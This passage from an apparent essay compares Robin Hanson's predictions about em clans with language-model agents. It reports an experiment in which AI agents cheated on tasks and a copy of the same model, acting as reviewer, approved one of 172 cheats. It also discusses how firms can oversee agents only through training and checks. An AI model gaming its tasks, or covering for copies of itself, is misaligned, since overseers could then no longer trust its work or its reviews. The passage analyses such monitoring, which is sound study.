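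Hanson's predictions about life inside a clan have much less support, because he derived them from how people feel about family. He expected clans to protect their unity by not having members argue or compete, but companies can set copies of one model against each other whenever it is useful. There is also little sign of nepotism. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment was a copy of GPT-5.6 Luna, and it approved only one of 172 cheats by other copies.

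It is less clear whether firms will grow. Hanson expected them to, partly because of trust between clans and firms, which agents don't supply. Cheaper management could also help firms grow, since one agent led 999 others through a proof and no human manager could closely supervise that many people. So far this has worked where a computer could check every piece of the work.

Hanson's workers also have careers. A John who cheats damages the prospects of every other John, so the clan has good reason to stop him. A language-model agent that shuts down after its task has no future work to lose. The company that sells the model has a reputation to protect, but it can influence the agent only through training, instructions and checks on its work. An employer choosing between models would therefore learn more from tests like Vaid's than from knowing that each model's copies are identical.
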